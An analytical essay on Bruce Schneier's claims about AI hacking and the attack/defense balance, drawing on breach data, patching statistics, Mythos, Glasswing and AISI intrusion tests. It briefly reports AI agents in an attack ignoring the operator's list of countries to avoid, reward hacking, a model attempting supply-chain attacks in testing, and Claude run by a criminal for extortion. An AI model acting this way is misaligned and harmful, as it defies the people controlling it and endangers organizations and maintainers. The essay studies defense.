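# Bruce Schneier's "The Coming AI Hackers" and the case that AI favors attackers

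## What the 2021 essay argues, and which side Schneier thinks AI favors

Bruce Schneier is an American security technologist who writes the blog *Schneier on Security* and the monthly newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, and teaches public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. In April 2021, the school's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs published his essay *The Coming AI Hackers*. Schneier argued that AI systems will find and exploit flaws in software, and will do the same to tax codes, financial markets and other systems of rules.

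Schneier expected AI to help attackers at first but defenders in the long run, at least in software. People often cite his 2021 essay for the view that AI favors attackers. The usual argument for that view is that an attacker needs only one flaw, repair lags behind discovery, and nobody can fix old systems quickly. Schneier accepts much of this argument. In 2026 he still expected defenders to come out ahead eventually, but he was much more worried about the years before they do.

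### Vulnerabilities, exploits and hacks

All software contains mistakes, or bugs. A modern application has hundreds or thousands of them, and most do no harm. A bug is a vulnerability if someone can deliberately trigger it to gain an advantage. Schneier's example is the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. Equifax's website for consumer complaints relied on Apache Struts, a software package that had a vulnerability. Chinese military hackers used the vulnerability to enter the website, then moved into other parts of the network. They found usernames and passwords that gave them access to even more of the network, and over four months they downloaded personal information about 147 million people.

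An exploit is a method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, in this case whatever got the hackers through the website. A patch is a change that removes the vulnerability, but it protects a company like Equifax only once the company installs it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people who maintain the software don't yet know about, so there is no patch for it.

Schneier calls the Equifax break-in a hack, which he defines as a clever, unintended exploitation of a system that subverts the system's rules or norms at the expense of some other part of it. He also gives a simpler definition, which doesn't require that anyone lose: a hack is something that a system allows but its designers neither intended nor foresaw. *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), adapted from his talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, keeps the simpler definition but replaces "unintended"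 with "unwanted". That is an improvement, because designers sometimes welcome a use they never planned. Under either wording, the rules that matter are the system's own. The Equifax intruders broke the law, but the Struts code permitted everything they did.

The tax code is a harder test of the definition. Schneier treats it as code in the programmer's sense, because it takes in financial information and produces an amount of tax. In the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a company assigns its intellectual property to subsidiaries abroad and uses a combination of Irish and Dutch firms to shift profits to places with little or no tax. This is a hack because each country's law allows its part of the arrangement, no legislature planned the whole, and other taxpayers bear the cost. By Schneier's account, a typo in the 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act classed military death benefits as earned income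 and left bereaved families with surprise bills of $10,000 or more. That effect was also unintended, but no taxpayer can use the mistake to pay less, so it is a bug but not a vulnerability that someone could hack.

A tax break that a lobbyist slips into a bill fails the test for another reason. The provision does what its author wanted, so the tax code is working as designed. Schneier says the lobbyist has instead hacked the process that makes tax law, much as a programmer who plants a secret entrance in a product hacks the process that makes software. He admits that the definition is subjective, because applying it requires deciding who the designers were and what they intended.

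### AI as a tool for manipulating people, and AI as a hacker

Schneier makes two claims about AI. The first, which gets less attention, is that people will use AI to hack other people. He counts the human mind as a system, full of mental shortcuts that suited life in small family groups and that advertisers and con artists now exploit. Automated manipulation was crude when he wrote. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality. Perhaps half were submitted under stolen identities, and 1.3 million came from a single template with a few words altered. A later experiment produced more convincing comments. Researchers used a text-generating program to submit 1,000 comments on a Medicaid question, each of which read like the work of a different person, and officials accepted them all as genuine until the researchers told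 them otherwise.

Schneier extrapolates from there to what he calls persona bots, AIs that pose as individuals online, each with a history and a personality. A persona bot spends most of its time chatting in a gardening or knitting group and occasionally posts something political. One such bot changes nothing, but Schneier asks what happens when there are thousands or millions. He also expects AI to increase the scale of phishing, in which someone sends emails under a false identity to trick the recipients. Most phishing emails are generic and easy to spot. The costly ones are tailored, such as a message in the chief executive's name asking someone in the finance department for a wire transfer, and AI can automate the tailoring. Schneier argues that a machine can persuade far more people at once than a person can, each with their own message, though he does not claim that it is more persuasive.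 He adds that the people who paid for these machines want something from those they persuade.

This first claim bears on the question of attack and defense because a company can't patch its employees the way it patches its software. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), Schneier predicted that as software gets harder to break, attackers will target users instead, through deception and stolen passwords. He said he was unsure how to think about that contest.

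His second claim is that AI systems will become hackers themselves. Someone can tell an AI to look for flaws, or an AI with some other goal can achieve it in a way its designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Schneier thinks reward hacking is more dangerous because nobody may notice it.

Schneier calls AI hacking different in kind from human hacking, which has always had limits. Finding a new hack takes people expertise, time, creativity and luck, and even a ruthless person worries about reputation and punishment. Computers had already loosened some of these limits. High-frequency traders do what traders always did, but their superhuman speed has created a different sort of market. Computers also increase scale. By 2021 DoNotPay, an automated service for contesting parking tickets, had helped to overturn hundreds of thousands of them in cities such as London and New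 York. AI can also widen the scope of a hack. AI systems already had a hand in decisions about bail, loans and jobs, so a hack of one system could do harm in many parts of life. The institutions that deal with hacks developed at the pace of human hackers. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) added sophistication to speed, scale and scope, and noted that an AI agent needs to excel in only one of the four to be useful.

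### The Cyber Grand Challenge and two forecasts

The essay's main evidence that machines can hack is a contest. Since the mid-1990s hackers have played "capture the flag", in which teams defend their own computers while attacking everyone else's. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, staged a version for machines, the Cyber Grand Challenge. One hundred teams entered, and seven finalists met at DEF CON in Las Vegas. The organizers supplied custom software that nobody had analyzed before. For ten hours, without human help, the finalists' systems searched it for vulnerabilities, exploited them against their rivals and patched their own copies. A system called Mayhem, from a team in Pittsburgh, won. It then played against human teams in the conference's own capture-the-flag event, where it was the only machine, and came last. The Cyber Grand Challenge had not been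 repeated when Oberhaus wrote *Prepare for AI Hackers* (2023), a profile of Schneier and his ideas for *Harvard Magazine*.

The contest showed that a program could find and use flaws in unfamiliar code, but it is weak evidence about which side gains, because every finalist both attacked and defended, and no customers had to test and install the repairs. Mayhem's makers later turned it into a product that protects networks for clients including the Department of Defense.

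Although Mayhem finished last, Schneier expected AI entrants to improve every year while human teams stayed much the same. He forecast that AI would come to beat the humans routinely, probably in less than a decade, which meant by 2031. In June 2025 an AI company, XBOW, reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report vulnerabilities, after submitting more than 1,000 in a few months. That August the seven teams in a new DARPA contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing time. Adkins and colleagues judged in October 2025 that AI agents rivaled elite human hackers and sometimes surpassed them, although the very best people probably still had an edge. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found vulnerabilities in operating systems and internet infrastructure that thousands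 of developers had missed, and turned them into working exploits without expert guidance. None of these results came from a capture-the-flag match against human teams, but as a forecast about the skill those matches test, Schneier's guess came true about five years after he made it.

He also wrote that fully autonomous AI cyberattacks were still years away. Four years later, in August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to run an extortion campaign from start to finish. Claude scouted and broke into networks, stole passwords, chose which data to take, worked out how much money to demand and wrote the threatening emails. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article for the investment firm a16z, describes a larger attack. On August 31, 2026, a single operator set a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap model that anyone can download,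 on a print-management server that schools and offices use around the world. The agents built a test lab, wrote exploits for two bugs that had become public four days earlier, and fetched a list of targets. They broke into the first victim in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds, and the security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries.

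Whether that counts as "entirely" autonomous depends on how much weight one gives to the operator who picked the target. The operator had only loose control, since the agents ignored a list of 28 countries they had been told to avoid. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has handled similar incidents. Whitehouse's *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026), by the centre's chief technology officer, reports that the agents exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no ability that an ordinary attacker lacks. The agents were faster and more persistent, and they cost little to run. So speed and scale have arrived much as Schneier said they would, but the attackers in these incidents did not need the sophistication he also predicted.

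### His verdict on attack and defense, 2018 to 2026

Schneier had written about the balance between attack and defense three years before the Belfer essay, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (2018). There he assumed that attack has long had the advantage on the internet, and he blamed the human part of defense. A computer can launch an attack in milliseconds and infect millions of machines, but people have to look at the data, tell real attacks from false alarms and decide what to do, and people are slow and get bored. If AI takes over that work at computer speed, defenders gain more than attackers, because human slowness was hurting defenders more. He concluded that AI could tip the balance toward defense, though in his last lines he wrote only of "bringing defense up to par with offense".

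By 2021 he had a different argument, based on who searches the code first. If a software company runs a flaw-finding AI on its product before release and patches what it finds, an attacker who later uses the same kind of tool will find nothing. Schneier could imagine software vulnerabilities becoming "a thing of the past" if the whole industry did this. The argument assumes, though he does not say so, that the attacker's tool is no better than the company's. Testing before release also does not protect code that has already been released. Attackers can search that code too, and often nobody can patch it, which is why he warned that the transition would be dangerous.

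In the 2021 essay, Schneier predicted that AI hacking of software would be dangerous at first but would later favor defense. He thought defense would also win eventually with laws and regulations, but only if governments learn to amend them quickly. He declined to make a prediction about AI in general. He did not know whether defensive AI could detect an attack in progress and respond, or warn people that a bot was manipulating them. These distinctions were soon lost, partly because of Schneier himself. In his *Wired* version from the same month, *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), he said without qualification that AI hackers will favor the defense in the long run, in software, tax codes and finance alike.

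Schneier's October 2025 article with the security specialists Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron reads like a change of mind. The three wrote that the balance had long leaned toward attackers, that AI now threatened "to tip the scales completely", and that defenders could no longer count on having time to patch after a vulnerability became known. Their warning holds unless new kinds of AI-assisted defense arise. Most of the second half sketches what those defenses might look like, up to networks that find and repair their own flaws, but the three writers label all of this speculation and don't say whether attackers or defenders will win in the end.

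A few months later, Schneier said in an interview for Rosenblatt's *How AI can boost defenders* (2026), on Google Cloud's site, that AI benefits attackers more in the short term. Old code is vulnerable, he said, and attackers have no bureaucracy or procurement department to slow them down. He had not yet seen good defensive AI tools. He still bet on defenders in the long term, though he expected "a rocky road" on the way, and his reason was the one he had given in 2018, that attackers already operate at computer speed and defenders will eventually catch up.

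After the Mythos announcement, Schneier restated his position several times that spring, not always consistently. In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), dated April 13, he wrote that defenders currently had the advantage, because finding a flaw so it can be fixed is easier for an AI than finding it and also building an attack. He expected this advantage to shrink as stronger models reached the public. On May 14, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), he wrote nearly the opposite, that finding and exploiting seems easier than finding and fixing. He does not explain the change. Most likely, in April he was comparing two tasks for an AI, while in May he was also thinking of the many systems that nobody can patch or bothers to patch.

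The spring articles do agree on the outcome. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) wrote that autonomous hacking favors "the defense eventually, probably", especially in systems that are easy to patch and check, such as phones and web browsers. They denied that it would create a permanent imbalance, but thought there might first be a few years of constant hacks. In the May article, too, the short term is more dangerous and the endgame favors defenders who use AI.

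In 2026 Schneier still expected defense to win in the long run, as he had in 2018, though "probably" is weaker than the Belfer essay's statement that defense "will prevail in the end". His estimate of the trouble before then has grown. In 2021 he described the transition as dangerous but did not say how long it would last. By 2025 he thought it might overwhelm defenders altogether, and in 2026 he spoke of it lasting years. His blog post *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance* passes on a more definite estimate from Miessler, another security writer, who gives attackers the advantage for three to five years, and for much longer against less advanced defenders.

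Schneier's forecast is hard to refute because he has set no date, so any bad year can count as part of the transition. New software is a better test. If he is right, programs that developers check for vulnerabilities with AI before release should become steadily harder to break, even if older programs fare badly. The evidence from spring 2026 is mixed. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and fixed them, but in April Schneier observed that the programs AI writes on demand were generally full of vulnerabilities.

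## Does an attacker need only one flaw?

An attacker has to find only one open flaw, so a defender has to close every flaw an attacker could use. This is literally true of any system with more than one way in, including a house with several windows. The case that AI favors attackers depends on how hard the open flaw is to find, which this claim leaves out.

### Anderson's calculation

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, gave a numerical example of the premise that an attacker needs only one flaw in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He supposed that Windows 2000, with its 35 million lines of code, had a million bugs, each of which would show up once in a billion hours of testing. In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to get the names of informers in Belfast from a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test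 for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together give him ten million hours of testing a year.

At those rates a tester finds one bug per 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds one in his first year. Anderson wrote that Brian finds 100,000 in the same year and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, but both figures are ten times too high for the hours Anderson gives him. Brian's ten million hours produce 10,000 bugs, which is 1% of the total, so he has only a 1% chance of having found the bug Paddy is using, despite doing 10,000 times as much work. The error doesn't hurt the argument, because the correct figure is worse for Brian.

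Anderson considered three ways the defender's disadvantage might be reduced. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs 100 helpers, but that is still far less effort than Brian's. One change might also fix many bugs at once. If half the serious ones are of a single type, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) might remove every bug of that type. Or the makers could keep the security-critical part of the system small enough to search completely. Anderson doubted that they would do this soon, since it would make applications harder to write. He concluded that "attack is simply easier than defense".

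### When one flaw is enough

A simpler model shows what this conclusion depends on. Suppose defenders have fixed a share d of the usable flaws in a program, and attackers find k of those flaws at random, independently of the defenders. Each flaw the attackers find has probability d of already being fixed. The probability that all k are fixed is therefore d^k, and the probability that at least one still works is 1 − d^k.

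If d is 0.9, an attacker with one flaw has a 10% chance of success, and an attacker with ten has a 65% chance. If defenders raise d to 0.99, the attacker with ten flaws has only about a 10% chance. Cutting the unfixed share to a tenth therefore roughly offsets a tenfold increase in the flaws an attacker finds. In Anderson's story, d is 0.01 after a year, so one flaw is nearly always enough. Needing only one flaw helps the attacker much less when d is close to 1 and k is small.

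The model also treats the two sides' searches as independent. Anderson made the same assumption when he wrote that "different testers find different bugs". That is reasonable for people with different habits and tools, but two organizations that run similar AI models on the same code will tend to find the same flaws. Suppose nine in ten of the attacker's finds are flaws the defender fixed after its own model found them, and the rest are random. With d at 0.9, the chance that any one find still works falls from 10% to 1%, and the chance that at least one of ten works falls from 65% to about 10%.

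There is some evidence that different models find the same flaws. According to *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published Mythos results with smaller, cheaper models. Confirming a published flaw is easier than finding it first, so this probably overstates how often two models would find the same flaw independently. Such overlap helps defenders only if they search first and get the fix installed in time, and it helps much less if the attacker has the better model.

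### Are flaws sparse or dense?

An older dispute about how many flaws there are underlies the model. Schneier (2014) discussed it in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, when considering whether the US government should report the flaws it finds or keep them for spying. If flaws are sparse, every fix improves security, because it removes a flaw that an enemy may already be using, and defenders can eventually fix most of them. If flaws are plentiful, those one country finds will mostly differ from those its rivals find, so fixing them makes little difference. Schneier thought they were plentiful. That view is hard to reconcile with his later hope that software vulnerabilities might disappear, unless AI makes searching so easy that even a plentiful supply runs out.

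Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) proposed a third answer. Flaws are sparse in a program that many people have studied closely, such as the browser Chrome, and each fix helps. But the world has an enormous amount of code, and it changes fast enough to keep adding new flaws. On this view, defenders can secure individual programs without reducing the total number of flaws.

One way to test the dispute is to measure rediscovery, or how often a second party independently finds the same flaw. If flaws are sparse, people should often find the same ones. For example, two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for three years. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL and counted those that two different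 parties had reported. The overall rate was 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. These figures come from the October 2017 revision. The first version put Chrome and Firefox about three percentage points higher, partly because the team had counted duplicate reports generated by Google's own testing software.

The think tank RAND arrived at lower figures the same year. Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a collection of zero-days that a private group had kept for its own use. CyberScoop reported that outsiders had found 0.87% of a given stockpile after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that the collection was small and may have been unusual. The two studies also looked at different flaws. Herr and his co-authors used flaws that people had reported to the software's makers,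 often for a reward, and reward hunters tend to look in the same places. A group that keeps flaws secret has reason to prefer ones that nobody else is likely to find.

Both results are closer to the dense view, since most flaws had only one known finder. But both studies came out before AI models could search code well. If thousands of people now search with the same few models, rediscovery should become more common.

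### What Mozilla found in Firefox

Mozilla's work on Firefox in early 2026 is a more recent test. Schneier (2026) quotes Mozilla's account in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. The Firefox team first searched the browser with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and fixed 22 security bugs. It then used an early version of Mythos Preview, which found 271 more. A summary of Mozilla's follow-up post, daily.dev's *Behind the scenes hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, classes 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

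Mozilla took the discovery of these bugs as good news. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, who called the defects "finite" and said defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla added that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. This is some evidence against the worry that each stronger model will uncover a new kind of flaw that nobody could have looked for. Schneier agreed that the technology favors defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

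The same numbers can support the opposite view. Even if the two searches together found every flaw in Firefox, the first had found only 22 of 293, or 7.5%. Mozilla's earlier work would have done little to hinder an attacker who had Mythos at that point. The second search may have missed flaws too, since Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across its April releases and 152 of them were not among the 271 that search found.

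The best test would be to run a stronger model on the repaired browser and see whether it finds far fewer flaws. Results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, are suggestive but do not settle the question for Firefox. Gooding says in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model found exploitable zero-days in browser and operating-system targets by itself. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a test in which models look for zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" category.

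Errata Security's answer fits this evidence best. A single program like Firefox probably has a limited number of flaws, though in early 2026 it had far more than Mozilla's first search suggested. Defenders can find and fix the flaws if they keep using models as good as the attackers', but most of the world's code has no team like Mozilla's to do this.

### More attackers, but not always more flaws

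Schneier's argument that AI will increase the number of attackers is also a reason to expect k to rise. In his July 2026 essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, he observes that for most of history people needed a skill to do what it made possible. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. That was partly bravado, but whatever they could do required real expertise. Later, "script kiddies" who understood little ran tools that others had written. AI goes further because it can carry out an attack with minimal direction from someone who has no skill.

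Schneier also thinks these newcomers are more dangerous because they get the ability from a machine and skip the long training that teaches a moral code along with the skill. Any doctor knows how to poison someone, but murderous doctors are rare, which he attributes to that training. He doesn't expect AI companies' guardrails to stop the newcomers for long, because anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer without guardrails.

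He goes too far in also saying that these smaller open models are "just as good" as the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, at least when several work together. Britain's AI Security Institute found that open models still trailed the leading ones at hacking tasks, though by less than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. Its comparison covered progress up to February 2026, before Mythos. A lag of some months would still give defenders only a short time when they alone have the better tools.

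More attackers do not automatically mean a larger k, because k counts distinct flaws, not people. If a thousand beginners give the same model the same program, they may all find the same few flaws. A reader commenting on Schneier's essay similarly argued that defenses able to stop one such attacker will stop them all. Extra attackers matter more when they choose different targets, including the many small organizations that attackers used to ignore, or when they run a model repeatedly and get different results each time.

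### An intrusion takes several steps

The main objection to the premise is that one flaw rarely gets an attacker everything. The Equifax hackers used one to enter a website, but they still had to work their way through the network to reach the data, and defenders could have caught them at any point. If an intrusion takes n steps and defenders notice each with probability p, the attacker finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^n. With ten steps and a 20% chance of detection at each, that is about 11%. Here the defender needs to notice only one of the ten steps. But this formula also assumes independence. If nobody reads the alarms, every step goes unnoticed, and adding more steps doesn't improve the chance of catching the attacker.

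In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested AI attackers against AI defenders in 23 capture-the-flag matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one AI agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's, and every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The matches gave 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defense.

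Attackers got into the other machine in 13 of the 46 attempts, or 28.3%. Six went on to capture the first flag, and only one gained full control and captured the second. Defenders patched at least one vulnerability 54.3% of the time, a statistically significant lead over the attackers. But under the premise, a defender must do more than patch one vulnerability, and some agents damaged the services they were meant to protect. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when the researchers also required them to keep their services running throughout, and to 15.2% when they further required that no attacker get in. Neither of these lower rates differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

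Balassone and colleagues read this as near-parity and as evidence against an inevitable attacker advantage, but the sample is too small to show parity. For the strictest measure, the 95% confidence interval runs from a defender lead of 3.6 percentage points to an attacker lead of 29.7. That measure is also hard on defenders. Attackers failed to get in 33 times, but defenders that had patched nothing or had interrupted a service got no credit for those failures. The contest also left out most of what makes either job hard in practice. Defenders started with administrator passwords and didn't have to deliver tested patches to customers, attackers had only 15 minutes, and people sometimes had to step in to redirect the agents.

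With more time and better models, attackers now fail partway through an attack less often. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network in three of ten attempts. On average, it completed 22 steps. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run without human help.

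Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so on this network running a weaker model repeatedly did not match using a stronger one.

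*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways the test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network ran automated protection software but had no security team and no person or AI to respond to an intrusion. Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onward. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old systems, though in a real company those might help an attacker as often as they got in the way.

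The result weakens one form of the objection, that an AI will get stuck somewhere in a long attack unless someone has left it an easy path. It does not test whether defenders would have noticed, because there were none. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes two exercises, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in August 2026, in which the agency's staff played the attackers against real organizations with their own security teams. They got into both organizations by tricking employees with emails. At one, a government body, the attackers read the security staff's email and learned that the staff had received alerts about the intrusion but hadn't acted on them, partly because the alerts were buried among thousands of false alarms.

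At a water organization, defenders cut off the three affected workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. To continue the exercise, insiders had to give the attackers access as if nobody had noticed. The attackers then reached sensitive business systems and cloud services before defenders caught them again, on a machine at the edge of the plant's control network. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours. The water organization's staff would have had plenty of time to stop an intrusion that long, but the government body might never have noticed it.

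## Does repair lag discovery, and what happens to systems that cannot be repaired?

Finding a flaw protects the computers at risk only once someone has written a patch and installed it. AI has made finding flaws much faster. Whether this favors attackers depends on how much AI also speeds up writing and installing patches, and on what happens to systems that never get one.

### From finding a flaw to installing a patch

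*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes what usually happens when an outsider finds a flaw in software. The finder privately tells the software's maker. The maker confirms the flaw, decides how urgent it is, writes a patch and tests that the patch breaks nothing. It then releases the patch with a public notice that names the vulnerable versions. Each customer checks whether it runs one of those versions, tests the patch with its own systems and installs it.

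AI speeds up the first step, finding flaws, the most. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several companies with access to Mythos Preview were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. AI also helps write patches. Google and Meta have used language models to fix flaws that their automated testing found. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan suggest that AI agents could also confirm flaws by trying exploits against a working copy of a system until they have weeded out the false alarms.

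The other steps mostly wait on people. A volunteer who maintains an open-source project has to read the report and approve the change. Large organizations test updates before installing them, because a bad update can stop the business. Contracts also cause delay. Schneier notes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that vendors decide when patches come out, and that license agreements would have to change before customers could let an AI repair the software they buy. One reader commented that makers of safety-critical systems have to put a fix through a long approval process before releasing it. The reader expected the approval rules to change, but only over years.

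The delays add up when one company's product contains another's code. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, had a simple fix that people running ordinary web servers could install quickly. But OpenSSL was also inside industrial control systems and network firewalls, whose users had to wait for each manufacturer to rebuild its software, test it and send out an update. Murphy and Stone say this took weeks, and that some users never got an update because the manufacturer had gone out of business.

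### The exposure window

A system's exposure window is the time from the first working exploit until that system is patched. If the patch comes first, the window is zero.

Suppose an attacker and a software maker both learn of a flaw on day 0, and a customer installs the patch on day 20. If the attacker needs 30 days to write an exploit, the customer is protected in time. If AI produces the exploit on day 1, the customer is exposed for 19 days, even though it patched just as quickly. If AI also saves the maker five days of confirming the flaw and writing the patch, the customer installs it on day 15 and is still exposed for 14 days. Most of the remaining delay is in testing and installation, so writing patches faster can't remove it.

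Releasing a patch can also start the window for attack, because an attacker can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw. Murphy and Stone describe a researcher who gave GPT-4 the patches for a flaw in a remote-login library and got a working attack. One of the two authors used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working only from the published descriptions and the projects' records of code changes. Both models were far weaker than those of 2026.

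### How long patches and exploits take

The American telecommunications company Verizon publishes an annual study of data breaches. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so all of its data predate Mythos. CyberScoop quotes a median of 43 days to patch a vulnerability fully, up from 32 the year before. The more than 13,000 organizations studied fully fixed 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers have already used, down from 38%. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) adds that 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a flaw, more than began with stolen passwords for the first time.

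Qualys, the security company that supplied much of the patching data, gives its own account in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), which counts every copy of a flaw that needs fixing. Four weeks after a flaw joined the government list, 35% of the copies were still open, up from 27% a year earlier. The median time from detecting a copy to fixing it stayed at nine days, but the workload grew by 78% in a year to 527 million copies. Defenders fell behind even though they fixed more copies than ever. Abbasi concludes that only automation can close the gap. Qualys sells automation, but the workload figures do suggest that working a little faster won't be enough.

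Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability was minus seven days in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). On average, attacks began a week before a patch existed. The figure was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. AI is probably not the main cause, since Kutscher says Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. The average leaves out the many flaws that nobody ever exploits.

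More recent data are less one-sided. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, examined 495 flaws that the company added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23.4% of them by the day the flaws were published, down from 28.9% in 2025. The median time from publication to known exploitation nevertheless fell from 120 days to 80 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*). VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that, for now, AI is more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

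VulnCheck's breakdown also shows that 148 of the 495 flaws, or 30%, had been public for more than a year before the first known attack. If a patch existed, a company could have taken months to install it and still been safe. Fast patching would not have helped against flaws that attackers used before publication. Patching speed matters most for flaws first attacked within a year after publication, and AI is likely to increase their number by turning public notices into exploits within hours.

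### Project Glasswing's repair record

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. It gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. It also searched open-source projects itself, and only that work has a public count. On November 2, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects, in many cases without outside review. The maintainers had patched 629 of them, or 12%.

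In May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to a count quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November they had patched a larger share, but the number of reported flaws without a patch had grown from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some had probably released patches that Anthropic had not noticed. Many were also overloaded. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By November the 90-day window no longer explained much. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, about 60% of the flaws reported by then would still have been unpatched more than five months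 later, though some of those reports may have been duplicates or mistakes.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts far fewer fixes, 217, and compares them with all 37,966 findings. That comparison is unfair because the total includes candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked yet, and maintainers can't fix what nobody has reported to them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco may fix flaws in their own products without those fixes appearing in the count.

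The figure of 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, which has differed from the headline count before. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 202 fixes in the ledger in September, when Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, that there was "something fishy" in the data that he did not understand. Even if the higher figure is right, most of the reported flaws remain unpatched.

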